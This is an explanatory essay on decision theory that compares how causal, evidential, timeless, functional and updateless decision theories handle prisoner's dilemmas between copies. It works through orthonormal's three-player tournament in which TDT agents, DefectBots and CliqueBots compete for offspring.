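# Selfishness among copies: should an agent care about the offspring of agents that decide as it does?

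## The prisoner's dilemma between copies

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. One of its harder problems is whether an agent that has copies should care how they fare, or whether it can do just as well by caring only about itself. A copy is another agent that runs the same decision procedure and so gives the same answer to the same problem. No two people are copies in this strict sense, but two runs of one computer program can be, and philosophers have reasoned since the 1970s about idealised twins who think alike at every step.

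Suppose someone runs one program in two closed rooms and gives both runs the same information. Each run can press one of two buttons. The first gives it two children, which are new agents running the same program. The second gives it none but gives the other run three. Each run has two children if both press the first button and three if both press the second. A run that cared only about having its own children would most like to press the first button while the other run pressed the second, which would give it five. This cannot happen between copies, because they both press the same button.

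So it seems the program should press the second button. The reason is less clear. Perhaps the program should value its copy's children as well as its own. Or perhaps it can stay entirely selfish, and should give only because its choice is correlated with its copy's.

### The game in its donation form

The two-button case is a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. A player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, second best if both cooperate, third best if both defect, and worst by cooperating while the other defects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed games with this structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the name and the story of two prisoners.

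Biologists and game theorists often use a simpler version, the donation game. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) treats it as a special case of the prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator bears a cost *c* to give the other player a larger benefit *b*, and a defector does neither. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
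|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | *b* − *c*, *b* − *c* | −*c*, *b* |
| Defect | *b*, −*c* | 0, 0 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting brings *b* and cooperating brings *b* − *c*. If the other player defects, defecting brings 0 and cooperating brings −*c*. Defecting is better by exactly *c* in both cases, so it dominates cooperating, and a player can see this without predicting what the other will do. Yet two players who both follow this argument get 0 each, when they could have had *b* − *c* each by cooperating.

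The buttons fit this table with *c* = 2 and *b* = 3 if we add two children to every payoff, which doesn't change how the payoffs compare. The sizes of *b* and *c* do affect how hard the game is. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) points out that as the cost approaches the benefit, the surplus from mutual cooperation shrinks to zero while the temptation to defect stays as large as *c*. With the buttons, mutual cooperation gives each player one more child than mutual defection, and defecting against a cooperator gives a player two more children than cooperating would.

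### The argument from symmetry

The dominance argument treats the other player's move as separate from one's own. Hofstadter (1983) argued against this in his June column for *Scientific American*. His was an early and influential statement of the case, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a sympathetic treatment from 1977.

For the June column, Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, sent a letter to twenty friends. Each was to answer "C" (cooperate) or "D" (defect), which would be their move against each of the nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator would get $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each player would therefore get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter told the players to get as much money as they could for themselves, and not to think about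 the group's total or about sharing the money later.

Hofstadter argues that if reasoning alone settles the question, then everyone who reasons correctly reaches the same answer, just as two schoolchildren in distant counties both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. The players don't need to communicate for this to hold. The only possible outcomes are therefore all C, which gives each player $57, and all D, which gives each player $19. Each player prefers $57, so each should choose C. Hofstadter used the word "superrational" for reasoners who expect one another to think this way and who know that the others expect it of them too.

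Fourteen of the twenty defected. They received $43 each and the six cooperators $15. One defector, Sidney Nagel, said that his choice would not affect anybody else's, so he might as well treat the others' moves as already fixed. We can learn little about copies from this result, because Hofstadter's friends were not copies and several of those who cooperated did so for reasons unconnected with symmetry. But it does show that his argument, as applied to people, rests on a weak premise, namely that reason dictates one answer and that everyone will find it. The argument doesn't need this premise for copies, because two runs of one program on the same input agree whether they reason well or badly.

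### What four decision theories recommend

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a twin prisoner's dilemma with payoffs in money. An agent who cares only about her own money is in a separate room from her twin. They cannot communicate, and both know that they reason in the same way. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. This is a donation game in which cooperating costs a player $1,000 and gives the other player $1,000,000, with an extra $1,000 for each player in every outcome.

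Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The agent's act does not cause her twin's, so she assigns the twin's cooperation some probability *p* and uses the same *p* for both of her options. In the donation form, cooperating is worth *pb* − *c* and defecting is worth *pb*, so defecting is better by *c* whatever *p* is. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and end with the poor outcome. Many philosophers defend this verdict on the ground that nothing the agent does can alter what her twin does.

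Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected outcome, given that she takes it. Let *d* be the probability that her twin cooperates given that she cooperates, minus the probability that her twin cooperates given that she defects. Cooperating is better when *d* times *b* exceeds *c*. For an exact copy, *d* is 1, so cooperating is better because *b* is greater than *c*. Cooperating can also be better with an inexact copy, provided *d* is above one in a thousand in the dollar version or above two thirds in the button game.

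EDT counts every correlation between an act and an outcome, even when the act does not cause the outcome, and this causes problems in other cases. In a standard counterexample, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. According to the usual form of EDT, an agent should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, even though abstaining does not prevent cancer.

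Timeless decision theory (TDT) takes into account an agent's correlation with its twin, but not the correlation in the lesion case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, summarised the theory in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this work first appeared. Under TDT, an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Yudkowsky gives the example of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Anyone who sees 56,088 on the first knows what the second displays, because the same arithmetical fact determines both results.

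A TDT agent treats her own decision like that product. She reasons that if her decision procedure outputs "cooperate", it does so in both rooms and she gets *b* − *c*, whereas if it outputs "defect", she gets 0, so she cooperates. The lesion does not run her decision procedure, so she treats its presence as the same in both cases and smokes.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a later, more formal version of TDT. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes it as CDT with two changes: the agent picks a rule instead of a single act, and she traces logical as well as physical consequences. The second change leads her to cooperate with a twin, but it also creates the theory's main unsolved difficulty. A program that cooperates on a given input does so of logical necessity, so the agent has to imagine something impossible when she asks what would follow if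 it defected. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory general account of such reasoning. This gap is harmless for exact copies, since the description of the case already settles which choices match.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which two FDT twins get 7 each, while two CDT twins get 4 each. An FDT agent defects against a CDT agent, because the CDT agent's choice does not depend on the same procedure, so FDT does not make an agent cooperative in general.

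Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses the policy that looked best before it learned which situation, or which copy, it is in. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) models the world as a program that calls the agent's program. When the agent receives an input, it finds every place where the world program calls it with that input, and picks the output that makes the world program run in the way the agent most prefers.

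UDT is called updateless because an agent's observations don't change which policy she follows. In one case, a predictor tosses a coin, asks the agent for $100 on heads, and on tails pays her $10,000 if she would have paid on heads. A UDT agent who sees heads still pays, because paying was the better policy before the toss. In the twin dilemma, the agent learns nothing comparable to the result of the toss. Both runs receive the same input and produce the same output, so the agent cooperates for much the same reason as under TDT.

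| Theory | What the agent supposes when she compares her options | Cooperate | Defect | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Her act changes; the twin's stays at probability *p* | *pb* − *c* | *pb* | Defect |
| EDT | She learns that she has taken the act | *b* − *c* | 0 | Cooperate |
| TDT/FDT | The shared procedure has a different output | *b* − *c* | 0 | Cooperate |
| UDT | Every run with this input follows a different policy | *b* − *c* | 0 | Cooperate |

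### Goals and decision procedures

The agent cares only about her own payoff in all four rows, so nothing in the table depends on kindness. The rows differ only in how she works out what follows from a choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish precisely between an agent's values and her decision procedure. In all the theories they compare, the agent multiplies the value she puts on each possible outcome by the probability that it would follow from an act, adds up the results, and chooses the act with the highest total. Her utility function contains the values and formally expresses her goals, while her decision procedure determines what "would follow from" means. They borrow the point from the philosopher James Joyce, who held that causal and evidential theorists share one account of valuing but disagree about the standpoint from which an agent should assess her acts.

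There are two ways to get a selfish CDT agent to cooperate with her copy. One is to change her decision procedure so that she makes a correlated choice, which is a choice made on the understanding that copies will choose the same way. The other is to keep the procedure and give her a copy-regarding goal, which also counts the success of her copies or relatives. Suppose she values each unit of her copy's payoff at *w* units of her own. She still gives up *c* by cooperating, but she now gains *wb* through the copy, so even a CDT agent cooperates once *w* is greater than *c*/*b*. With the buttons, the threshold is two thirds.

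Correlated choice rules out the two outcomes in which the players choose differently, but leaves the payoffs unchanged. If the players care enough about their copies, the payoffs change so that cooperation becomes the dominant move and no dilemma remains.

Two exact copies behave identically under either change, so an observer could not tell which one caused the behavior. The two changes lead to different behavior when the agent faces a relative whose program always defects. A selfish FDT agent defects, since the relative's move does not depend on hers. An agent who values the relative's payoff highly enough cooperates, losing *c* and getting nothing back.

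The distinction is somewhat less clear in UDT. Its utility function ranks whole histories of the world, and Wei Dai later pointed out in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that this assumes an agent without indexical values, meaning values that refer to "me", whoever I turn out to be. A selfish goal has to be a fixed concern for one particular run, such as the one in the left-hand room. This makes no difference between twins, because cooperation brings *b* − *c* to both runs. In less symmetrical games, the choice of whose payoff to care about can matter a good deal.

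### When the payoffs are children

A game played for money ends when the players collect their payoffs. If the payoffs are instead children who inherit their parent's program, those children go on to play, so each round's payoffs help determine who plays in the next.

In a population of *N* agents who meet in random pairs, suppose that *i* agents cooperate with everybody and the rest always defect. A cooperator has *i* − 1 other cooperators among her *N* − 1 possible partners, and a defector has *i*. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* shows that a cooperator's average payoff is lower than a defector's by *c* + *b*/(*N* − 1), whatever the mix. The small second term arises because a cooperator cannot be her own partner. If payoffs are numbers of children, the defectors' share grows in every generation, even though a population of only cooperators would grow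 faster than one of only defectors.

Selfish TDT agents who can read their partner's program fare better, because they cooperate with one another and defect against defectors. If they make up a share *x* of a large population, they average *x*(*b* − *c*) per game, while defectors average 0. In the button game, they have 2 + *x* children on average and defectors have 2. So when agents play in pairs, an agent that cares only about her own children also helps her program spread.

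The number of children an agent has is distinct from the share of later generations that runs her program. Maximal selfishness is the assumption that an agent values only the number of her own immediate children. A gift of three children reduces the giver's own number of children by the same amount whoever receives it, but it enlarges her own kind if the recipient is a copy and a rival kind if the recipient is a defector.

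*Decision Theory Paradox*, a LessWrong post (orthonormal, 2011), poses the puzzle about offspring by moving the game from pairs to groups of three, in a population of TDT agents and simple defectors. It assumes the agents are maximally selfish and excludes altruism towards kin, so that any cooperation has to come from how they decide.

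## A three-player tournament that selfish agents fail to win

In orthonormal's tournament, an imaginary experimenter called Omega looks after a large population of programs. In each round, Omega picks three agents at random and lets each read the code of the other two. Each agent then cooperates or defects. An agent that defects gets two children. An agent that cooperates gets none from its own move, but gives three children to each of the other two players. Omega then discards the three players and adds their children to the population before the next round. Every child runs its parent's program.

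An agent has two more children if it defects than if it cooperates, whatever the other two do. But if all three defect, they have two children each, and if all three cooperate, they have six each, so this is a three-player prisoner's dilemma. A selfish CDT agent always defects here, for the same reason it defects against a twin. It behaves just like a DefectBot, a program that always defects, so orthonormal's contest between TDT agents and DefectBots is also a contest between TDT and CDT.

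An agent plays only once, so it cannot build a reputation or take revenge. The population grows by at most 15 agents per round, slowly enough that Omega eventually picks any given agent with probability 1. A program's success therefore depends on its fertility, the expected number of children an agent has when Omega picks it.

Orthonormal assumes that agents are maximally selfish: "each agent is motivated solely to maximize its own number of children". A footnote rules out altruism towards kin. This matters because a TDT agent in the tournament has many relatives, all running the same program, and if it valued their children, it might cooperate for that reason alone.

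### What a TDT agent does in each trio

In a trio, a TDT agent supposes that any other TDT agent makes the same move as itself, and that a DefectBot defects regardless.

If both its partners are DefectBots, neither will give it anything. It has no children if it cooperates and two if it defects, so it defects.

If one partner is a TDT agent and the other a DefectBot, the two TDT agents make the same choice. By cooperating, the agent gives up two children of its own but gets three from the other TDT agent, so it cooperates.

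If both partners are TDT agents, cooperating brings three children from each of them, six in all, whereas defecting brings two. Again it cooperates.

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky lists mutual cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma among the theory's results, and the last two cases extend that result to three players. The extension depends on symmetry. The TDT agents have different goals, since each wants children of its own. But if two of them swapped places and goals, the game would be the same, so neither has a reason to choose differently from the other. Choosing at random would not help them either. If each TDT agent cooperates with probability *p*, each expects 2 + *p* children with one DefectBot present and 2 + 4*p* with none, and both are highest when *p* is 1.

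The table gives the number of children that each kind of agent leaves in each possible trio.

| Trio | Moves | Children of DefectBots | Children of TDT agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three DefectBots | All defect | 6 | 0 |
| Two DefectBots, one TDT agent | All defect | 4 | 2 |
| One DefectBot, two TDT agents | The TDT agents cooperate | 8 | 6 |
| Three TDT agents | All cooperate | 0 | 18 |

The TDT agents fall behind because of the trios with one DefectBot. If the two TDT agents defected, all three players would have two children. When they cooperate, each TDT agent gains one child and the DefectBot gains six. In a two-player game, a TDT agent can give nothing to a DefectBot, but with three players it can't give to its copy without giving the DefectBot the same amount. A maximally selfish agent doesn't mind, because the DefectBot's six extra children don't reduce its own three.

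Those six children do matter to the population, because they go on to play. In a follow-up post, *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* (2011), orthonormal notes that the puzzle depends on the rewards being new players. If Omega instead handed out something the players merely valued, cooperating in such trios would also be the best strategy in the long run.

### The balance with DefectBots

Let *x* be the share of DefectBots in a large population of DefectBots and TDT agents. When Omega picks an agent, its two partners include two DefectBots with probability *x*², one with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*), and none with probability (1 − *x*)².

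A DefectBot always has two children from its own move. It has six more if both partners are TDT agents, and none otherwise. Its fertility is therefore

2 + 6(1 − *x*)² = 6*x*² − 12*x* + 8.

A TDT agent has two children with two DefectBots, three with one, and six with none. Its fertility is

2*x*² + 3 · 2*x*(1 − *x*) + 6(1 − *x*)² = 2*x*² − 6*x* + 6.

Subtracting the second from the first gives 4*x*² − 6*x* + 2, which factorises as 2(1 − *x*)(1 − 2*x*). This is positive when *x* is below one half and negative when *x* is between one half and 1. DefectBots are therefore more fertile than the other agents when in the minority and less fertile when in the majority, so their share moves towards one half from either side.

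| Share of DefectBots | Fertility of a DefectBot | Fertility of a TDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 8 | 6 |
| 25% | 5.375 | 4.625 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 75% | 2.375 | 2.625 |
| Close to 100% | 2 | 2 |

It's easy to confuse an agent's fertility with the total number of children its group has. When DefectBots make up 25% of the population, TDT agents as a group have about 10.4 children per round and DefectBots about 4.0. DefectBots therefore have 28% of the children, so their share of the population grows. Orthonormal compares them to a small minority with a high birth rate.

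DefectBots spread more easily than TDT agents when rare. A few DefectBots among TDT agents have eight children per draw against the TDT agents' six. If they start at 1% of the population, their share doubles by the time the population has grown about sixfold. A few TDT agents among DefectBots have hardly any advantage, because a TDT agent benefits from its decision theory only when it meets another TDT agent. If they start at 1%, the population has to grow more than ten-billion-fold before their share doubles. Even close to the balance, the remaining gap only halves each time the population grows 32-fold, so luck in the early rounds affects the shares for a long time.

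### Other payoffs

The even split results from the particular numbers two and three. Suppose a defector gets *d* children and a cooperator gives *b* children to each of the other two players, with *b* greater than *d*. A TDT agent still makes the same choices, because it compares the *d* children it would get by defecting with the number it would get by cooperating, which is 0 against two DefectBots, *b* with one other TDT agent, and 2*b* with two.

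The fertility of a DefectBot is now *d* + 2*b*(1 − *x*)². That of a TDT agent is *dx*² + 2*bx*(1 − *x*) + 2*b*(1 − *x*)², which simplifies to *dx*² + 2*b*(1 − *x*). The difference between them is

(1 − *x*)[*d* − (2*b* − *d*)*x*],

and the two kinds balance where the square bracket is zero, at

*x*\* = *d*/(2*b* − *d*).

With *d* = 2 and *b* = 3, this is 2/4, or one half, as before. DefectBots do worse as the gift grows relative to what a defector keeps. If *b* is ten times *d*, their share settles at 1/19, or about 5%. In Orthonormal's example, defecting yields 200 children and cooperating gives 201 to each other player. The DefectBots' share is then 200/202, or 100/101, so they outnumber TDT agents by 100 to 1.

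If the gift is slightly smaller than *d*, the share of DefectBots instead falls towards zero. With *d* = 200 and *b* = 199, a TDT agent that meets one other TDT agent and a DefectBot would have 199 children if it cooperated and 200 if it defected, so it defects. TDT agents now cooperate only when all three players are TDT agents, so a DefectBot never gets a gift. It always has 200 children, while a TDT agent has 200 in mixed trios and 398 with two of its copies.

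When the gift rises from 199 to 201, the eventual share of DefectBots rises from zero to 99%. At 199, cooperating in a mixed trio would leave each of the two TDT agents with one child fewer. At 201, it gives each of them one more child and gives the DefectBot 402 more. TDT agents cooperate for any gain, however small, so they lose most heavily when they have almost nothing to gain from cooperating in mixed trios.

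### How much the TDT agents lose

Orthonormal says that in the original game the TDT agents reproduce at less than 30% of the rate they could have had. This figure compares whole groups. When half the population are DefectBots, a trio contains zero, one, two or three TDT agents with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The TDT agents in these trios together have 0, 2, 6 and 18 children, an average of 5.25. If there were no DefectBots, every trio would be all TDT agents and have 18 children. Dividing 5.25 by 18 gives 29%.

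Part of this drop arises because Omega picks fewer TDT agents, an average of 1.5 per trio at the balance instead of three. Each TDT agent that Omega picks has 3.5 children, which is 58% of the 6 it would have in a population without DefectBots. An agent that cares only about its own children would look at this number of children per picked agent.

To find the size of the two groups over a long tournament, we also have to subtract the players that Omega discards. On their own, TDT agents would add 15 to their number per round. At the balance they add 3.75, a quarter as many. The DefectBots also add 3.75 per round, though they would add 3 on their own. Most of what the TDT agents lose therefore disappears instead of going to the DefectBots, because so many trios no longer contain enough cooperators.

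### From averages to a random tournament

The calculation so far uses expected numbers of children, but Omega picks agents at random. In the answers to the puzzle, orthonormal models the average change in *x* with a differential equation and says that this is a heuristic, not a proof. A proof would have to show that the population approaches an even split with probability 1.

Mathematicians have studied processes like this one as urn models, in which coloured balls stand for individuals of different types and random draws add or remove balls. Schreiber's *Urn Models, Replicator Processes, and Random Genetic Drift* proves that the random shares follow the averaged differential equation more and more closely over time if three conditions hold: each draw changes the urn by a limited amount, the expected change in a large urn depends only on the mix of colours, and the number of balls grows at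 least in proportion to the number of draws. The tournament meets these conditions, because every round adds between 3 and 15 agents.

In the averaged equation for DefectBots and TDT agents, *x* changes in proportion to *x*(1 − *x*)²(1 − 2*x*), so it is at rest only when *x* is 0, one half or 1. The share of DefectBots in the random tournament therefore settles at one of these three values with probability 1. *Generalized Urn Models of Evolutionary Processes* (Benaïm, Schreiber and Tarrès, 2004) adds that the shares have a positive probability of settling at a stable balance they can reach, which includes the even split. The paper's examples include populations where parents die and their offspring replace them.

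It does not quite exclude the other two values. Benaïm and colleagues also prove that shares do not settle at an unstable balance, but that result covers only balances in which every type is present, and the unstable ones here are populations of a single type. Still, neither program can die out, because each player leaves at least two children. Neither program's share can easily shrink to zero either, because rare DefectBots are more fertile than the TDT agents around them, and in a large population rare TDT agents are at least as fertile as the DefectBots around them. Orthonormal's claim is therefore very probably right, though these theorems alone don't establish it.

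### Why CliqueBots take over

The TDT agents do even worse when orthonormal adds a third program, CliqueBot, which cooperates only if both other players are CliqueBots and defects otherwise. It needs no decision theory because it only has to check whether the other players' code matches its own.

Three CliqueBots cooperate and have six children each, just as three TDT agents do. The programs differ when two copies play against a DefectBot. Two TDT agents cooperate and have three children each, while the DefectBot has eight. Two CliqueBots defect, and all three players have two children each. Each CliqueBot thus has one child fewer than a TDT agent would, and the DefectBot has six fewer.

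A CliqueBot defects against a TDT agent whatever the TDT agent does, so the TDT agent treats it exactly as it treats a DefectBot. When two TDT agents play with a CliqueBot, they cooperate, and the CliqueBot takes their gifts and has eight children.

Let *x*, *y* and *z* be the shares of DefectBots, TDT agents and CliqueBots. The fertilities are:

| Program | Fertility |
|---|---|
| DefectBot | 2 + 6*y*² |
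| TDT agent | 2(1 − *y*)² + 6*y* |
| CliqueBot | 2 + 6*y*² + 4*z*² |

CliqueBots and DefectBots gain equally from pairs of TDT agents (the term 6*y*²), but CliqueBots also gain from one another (the added term 4*z*²). If each program starts with a third of the population, a DefectBot has about 2.67 children, a TDT agent 2.89 and a CliqueBot 3.11.

As long as any CliqueBots exist, they have more children than DefectBots, so the ratio of CliqueBots to DefectBots keeps rising. TDT agents cannot drive out both other types, because in a population made up almost entirely of TDT agents, a CliqueBot or DefectBot has eight children and a TDT agent has only six. The DefectBots therefore dwindle while the CliqueBots remain. Once the DefectBots are gone, a CliqueBot has 8*y*² − 10*y* + 4 more children than a TDT agent. This difference is always at least 0.875, so the CliqueBots then displace the TDT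 agents too.

Orthonormal reaches the same conclusion, but mentions an exception along the way. There is said to be a "tiny" region of mixtures, near three quarters DefectBots and one quarter TDT agents, in which TDT agents are more fertile than CliqueBots. The region exists, but the formulas show that it isn't tiny. A TDT agent is more fertile than a CliqueBot whenever

*z*² < *y*(1 − 2*y*)/2.

If CliqueBots are very rare, *z*² is practically zero, and the condition holds for every *y* between 0 and one half. This means that DefectBots make up more than half the population and there are some TDT agents. On a graph of *z* against *y*, the region where the condition holds is a half-disc with a radius of one quarter, centred on orthonormal's mixture, and it covers about 20% of all possible mixtures. For example, with 70% DefectBots, 20% TDT agents and 10% CliqueBots, a TDT agent has 2.48 children,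 a CliqueBot 2.28 and a DefectBot 2.24.

This means TDT agents can gain on CliqueBots for a long time, but the same program still wins in the end, because the number of CliqueBots per DefectBot rises inside the region too. Rare CliqueBots also gain very little from their rule, because it helps only when Omega happens to pick three of them together. When CliqueBots are 1% of the population, a CliqueBot's advantage over a DefectBot is 0.0004 children per draw.

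The takeover also depends on which other programs are in the population. *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* points out that CliqueBots are at a disadvantage to TDT in a more varied population because they defect against every program but their own.

### The agent's influence on which trios it meets

So far, each TDT agent has taken its trio as given and counted the children it could have there. Soon after orthonormal posted the answers, a reader objected that this ignores the effect of earlier rounds. The mix of programs an agent faces depends on what TDT agents did in those rounds, and all TDT agents run the same decision procedure.

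The effect can be large, because agents often wait a long time for their turn. At the even split, half of them wait while the population grows more than fivefold. If TDT agents refused to cooperate whenever a DefectBot was present, the DefectBots' share of a population of just these two programs would fall towards zero. A TDT agent picked late in the tournament could then expect almost six children, compared with about 3.5 under the policy derived above. Before its turn, an agent that cares only about its own children would therefore prefer that all TDT agents followed the stricter policy.

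Orthonormal accepted that the simple calculation was not enough, and compared the problem to a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver who can read faces will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if the hitchhiker is going to pay once they reach town. By then the hitchhiker is safe and paying seems pointless, but someone who would refuse to pay never gets the lift. Supporters of TDT expect an agent using it to pay, which suggests such an agent might also follow the stricter policy in the tournament.

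One reason to doubt this is that once a TDT agent sees that its partners are a TDT agent and a DefectBot, its trio is settled, and cooperating brings it three children instead of two. Refusing would help only through the trios that other TDT agents meet, or that it might have met itself. Orthonormal noted that TDT does not pay in the coin-toss case described earlier, where a UDT agent hands over $100 for the sake of an outcome that it already knows did not happen. If TDT agents likewise take their trio as settled, they cooperate and the DefectBots keep their half of the population. Orthonormal's own remedy keeps the decision theory and makes the agents care about their distant descendants.

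## Which change of goal repairs the result

Orthonormal set out this remedy on 2 September 2011 in *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*. TDT agents that cared about their distant descendants would cooperate only when both other players were also TDT agents. DefectBots would then never benefit from TDT agents' cooperation, and the TDT agents would outcompete them.

Saying that agents should care about their copies could mean any of three changes to an agent's goal. The agent could count its copies' children as well as its own. It could count later generations as well as its immediate children. Or it could aim for a larger share of the population instead of a larger number of agents.

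We can test each change on the mixed trio of two TDT agents and one DefectBot, where the TDT agents lose population share. If both TDT agents cooperate, each has three children and the DefectBot has eight. If both defect, all three players have two. We can call the policy of cooperating in the mixed trio "open" and the policy of cooperating only when all three players are TDT agents "strict".

### Whose children count

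A TDT agent that values its copy's children as much as its own cooperates, just as a maximally selfish one would, because the two TDT agents have six children between them if they cooperate and four if they defect. Giving the copy's children less weight doesn't change the choice, because each TDT agent has three children if they cooperate and two if they defect. If the agent also counts the DefectBot's children, the advantage of cooperating grows to 14 children against 6. Every player in the mixed trio has more children when the TDT agents cooperate, so an agent that also cares about the other players' children still cooperates.

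This change of goal alters what CDT agents choose, but it creates the same problem. If a CDT agent valued its copies' children as much as its own, it would give up two children in the mixed trio to give its copy three. It would also cooperate with two copies and defect against two DefectBots. A selfish TDT agent makes the same moves, so a population of such CDT agents and DefectBots would also settle at an even split.

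One participant in the LessWrong discussion *formalizing reflective inconsistency* considers the claim that an agent which cares about its own future, but not about its copies, will tend to modify itself so that its future copies care about each other. The participant objects that this modification doesn't always serve the agent's goal. In the mixed trio, the modification would achieve nothing, because TDT agents cooperate with or without it.

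Biologists disagree about a related question, which is how to count an animal's offspring. According to *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, one measure credits an animal with all its own offspring, while another leaves out those that are due to its neighbours. In the mixed trio, all three of each cooperating TDT agent's children are due to its copy. If we instead credit the agent with the three children it gives to its copy, the comparison is still three against two.

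### Number and share

An agent that wanted its program to have the largest possible share of the trio's children would defect instead of cooperating. If the two TDT agents cooperate, they have 6 of the 14 children, or 43%. If they defect, they have 4 of 6, or 67%.

A reader of orthonormal's answers argued that the agents should have had a goal of this kind from the start. The measure of success in the puzzle is the ratio of TDT agents to other agents, so a program that dominates the population with a given number of offspring beats one that has an extra child but ends up in the minority. The reader concluded that short-sightedness was only part of the problem, and that each agent should maximise its copies' share of the next generation.

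This goal's reference to copies matters. Suppose an agent cares only about the share of children that are its own. In the mixed trio, it has 3 of 14 children if both TDT agents cooperate and 2 of 6 if both defect, so it defects. But in a trio of three TDT agents, it has a third of the children whether they all cooperate or all defect, so it has no reason to cooperate even there.

Measuring the agent's own share against the whole population does not help either. If the population has *N* members before the round, it has *N* + 11 afterwards if the TDT agents in a mixed trio cooperate and *N* + 3 if they defect. The agent's own children make up 3/(*N* + 11) of the population if the TDT agents cooperate and 2/(*N* + 3) if they defect. Cooperating gives the larger share whenever *N* is above 13, so in a large population an agent that wants the largest share for its own children behaves like one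 that wants the most children.

Population size also matters in work on evolution. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (Chalub and Souza, 2025) describes a game in which each of *N* players can put one unit of money into a pool. The game multiplies the pool by *r* and divides it equally among all the players. If *r* is greater than *N*, a contributor gets back more than it put in, so a player that wants the highest payoff contributes. But a player that keeps its unit always finishes one unit ahead of the contributors.

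Chalub and Souza call a strategy "insuperable" if it guarantees that no other player gets a higher payoff than the player using it. They argue that when payoffs determine reproduction, small populations tend to evolve towards insuperable strategies, while large populations favour strategies that maximise payoff. In orthonormal's trios, defecting is insuperable, because a defector never has fewer children than another player. But in a large population, an agent gains little by holding back one rival.

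A goal can also lie between number and share. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a "degree of spite" that J. Morgan and K. Steiglitz introduced in 2003 for two-player games. An agent subtracts a fraction β of its opponent's payoff from its own. At β = 0 it cares only about its own payoff, and at β = 1 it cares only about the difference between the two payoffs.

Suppose a TDT agent in the mixed trio subtracts β for each of the DefectBot's children. Cooperating is then worth 3 − 8β and defecting 2 − 2β, so the agent defects if β is above one sixth. If it also counts its copy's children, the values are 6 − 8β and 4 − 2β, and it defects only if β is above one third. So β must be twice as large before an agent that cares about its copy stops giving to the DefectBot.

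### The quarter threshold

The tournament's outcome depends on each program's share of the whole population, which can change differently from its share of one trio. Compared with defecting, cooperating in the mixed trio adds two TDT agents and six DefectBots, so a quarter of the extra agents are TDT agents. Cooperating therefore raises TDT agents' share of the population if that share is below a quarter and lowers it if it is above a quarter.

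For example, suppose the two players would leave 200 TDT agents in a population of 1,000 by defecting, and 202 in 1,008 by cooperating. Cooperating would then give TDT agents a slightly larger share of the population. If the figures were instead 500 in 1,000 and 502 in 1,008, cooperating would give them a slightly smaller share.

The fertility formulas give the same threshold. Let *y* be the share of TDT agents. Under the open policy, a TDT agent has 2*y*(1 − 2*y*) more children per draw than a DefectBot. Under the strict policy, a DefectBot always has two children, because nobody gives it anything. A TDT agent also has two, unless both its partners are TDT agents, in which case it has six. With *x* as the share of DefectBots, its fertility is

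2 + 4(1 − *x*)²,

so its lead over a DefectBot is 4*y*². The two leads are equal when *y* is one quarter. In the table, a minus sign means that DefectBots have more children.

| Share of TDT agents | TDT agents' lead under the open policy | TDT agents' lead under the strict policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 75% | −0.75 | 2.25 |
| 90% | −1.44 | 3.24 |

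Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to tell when helping relatives spreads a trait, also gives one quarter if we count a DefectBot as less related to a TDT agent than a random member of the population is.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. If a defector gets *d* children and a cooperator gives *b* children to each of the other players, cooperating in the mixed trio adds 2(*b* − *d*) TDT agents and 2*b* DefectBots. The threshold is therefore (*b* − *d*)/(2*b* − *d*), which is always half the share at which TDT agents settle under the open policy. When *d* is 200 and *b* is 201, the threshold is 1 in 202, so an agent that cared about its program's share would stop cooperating in mixed trios almost at once.

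Wanting more children can also conflict with wanting a larger share of the population for one's program. Suppose the population contains CooperateBots, programs that always cooperate. A TDT agent that meets two of them defects and has eight children, but it has only six when it meets two copies of itself. It therefore has a reason to want CooperateBots to stay common if it wants children, but to want them gone if it wants its program to have a larger share.

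A reader suggested that selfish TDT agents might farm CooperateBots at the expense of their own share. Someone replied that they doubted the agents could both increase the CooperateBots' share and exploit them, and the payoffs support that doubt. If TDT agents always cooperate, every player has six children, so on average the shares stay the same. If a TDT agent defects against two CooperateBots, it has eight children and they have three each, so the CooperateBots' share shrinks. The TDT agents could increase that share only by having fewer children themselves.

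### Counting distant descendants

Under the strict policy, TDT agents are more fertile than DefectBots whatever the mix of the two, so their share tends to rise towards 100% from any starting point. Once they make up nearly the whole population, their number grows by almost 15 each round, compared with 3.75 at the even split. An agent that cares how many TDT agents exist in the distant future can therefore expect about four times as many under the strict policy.

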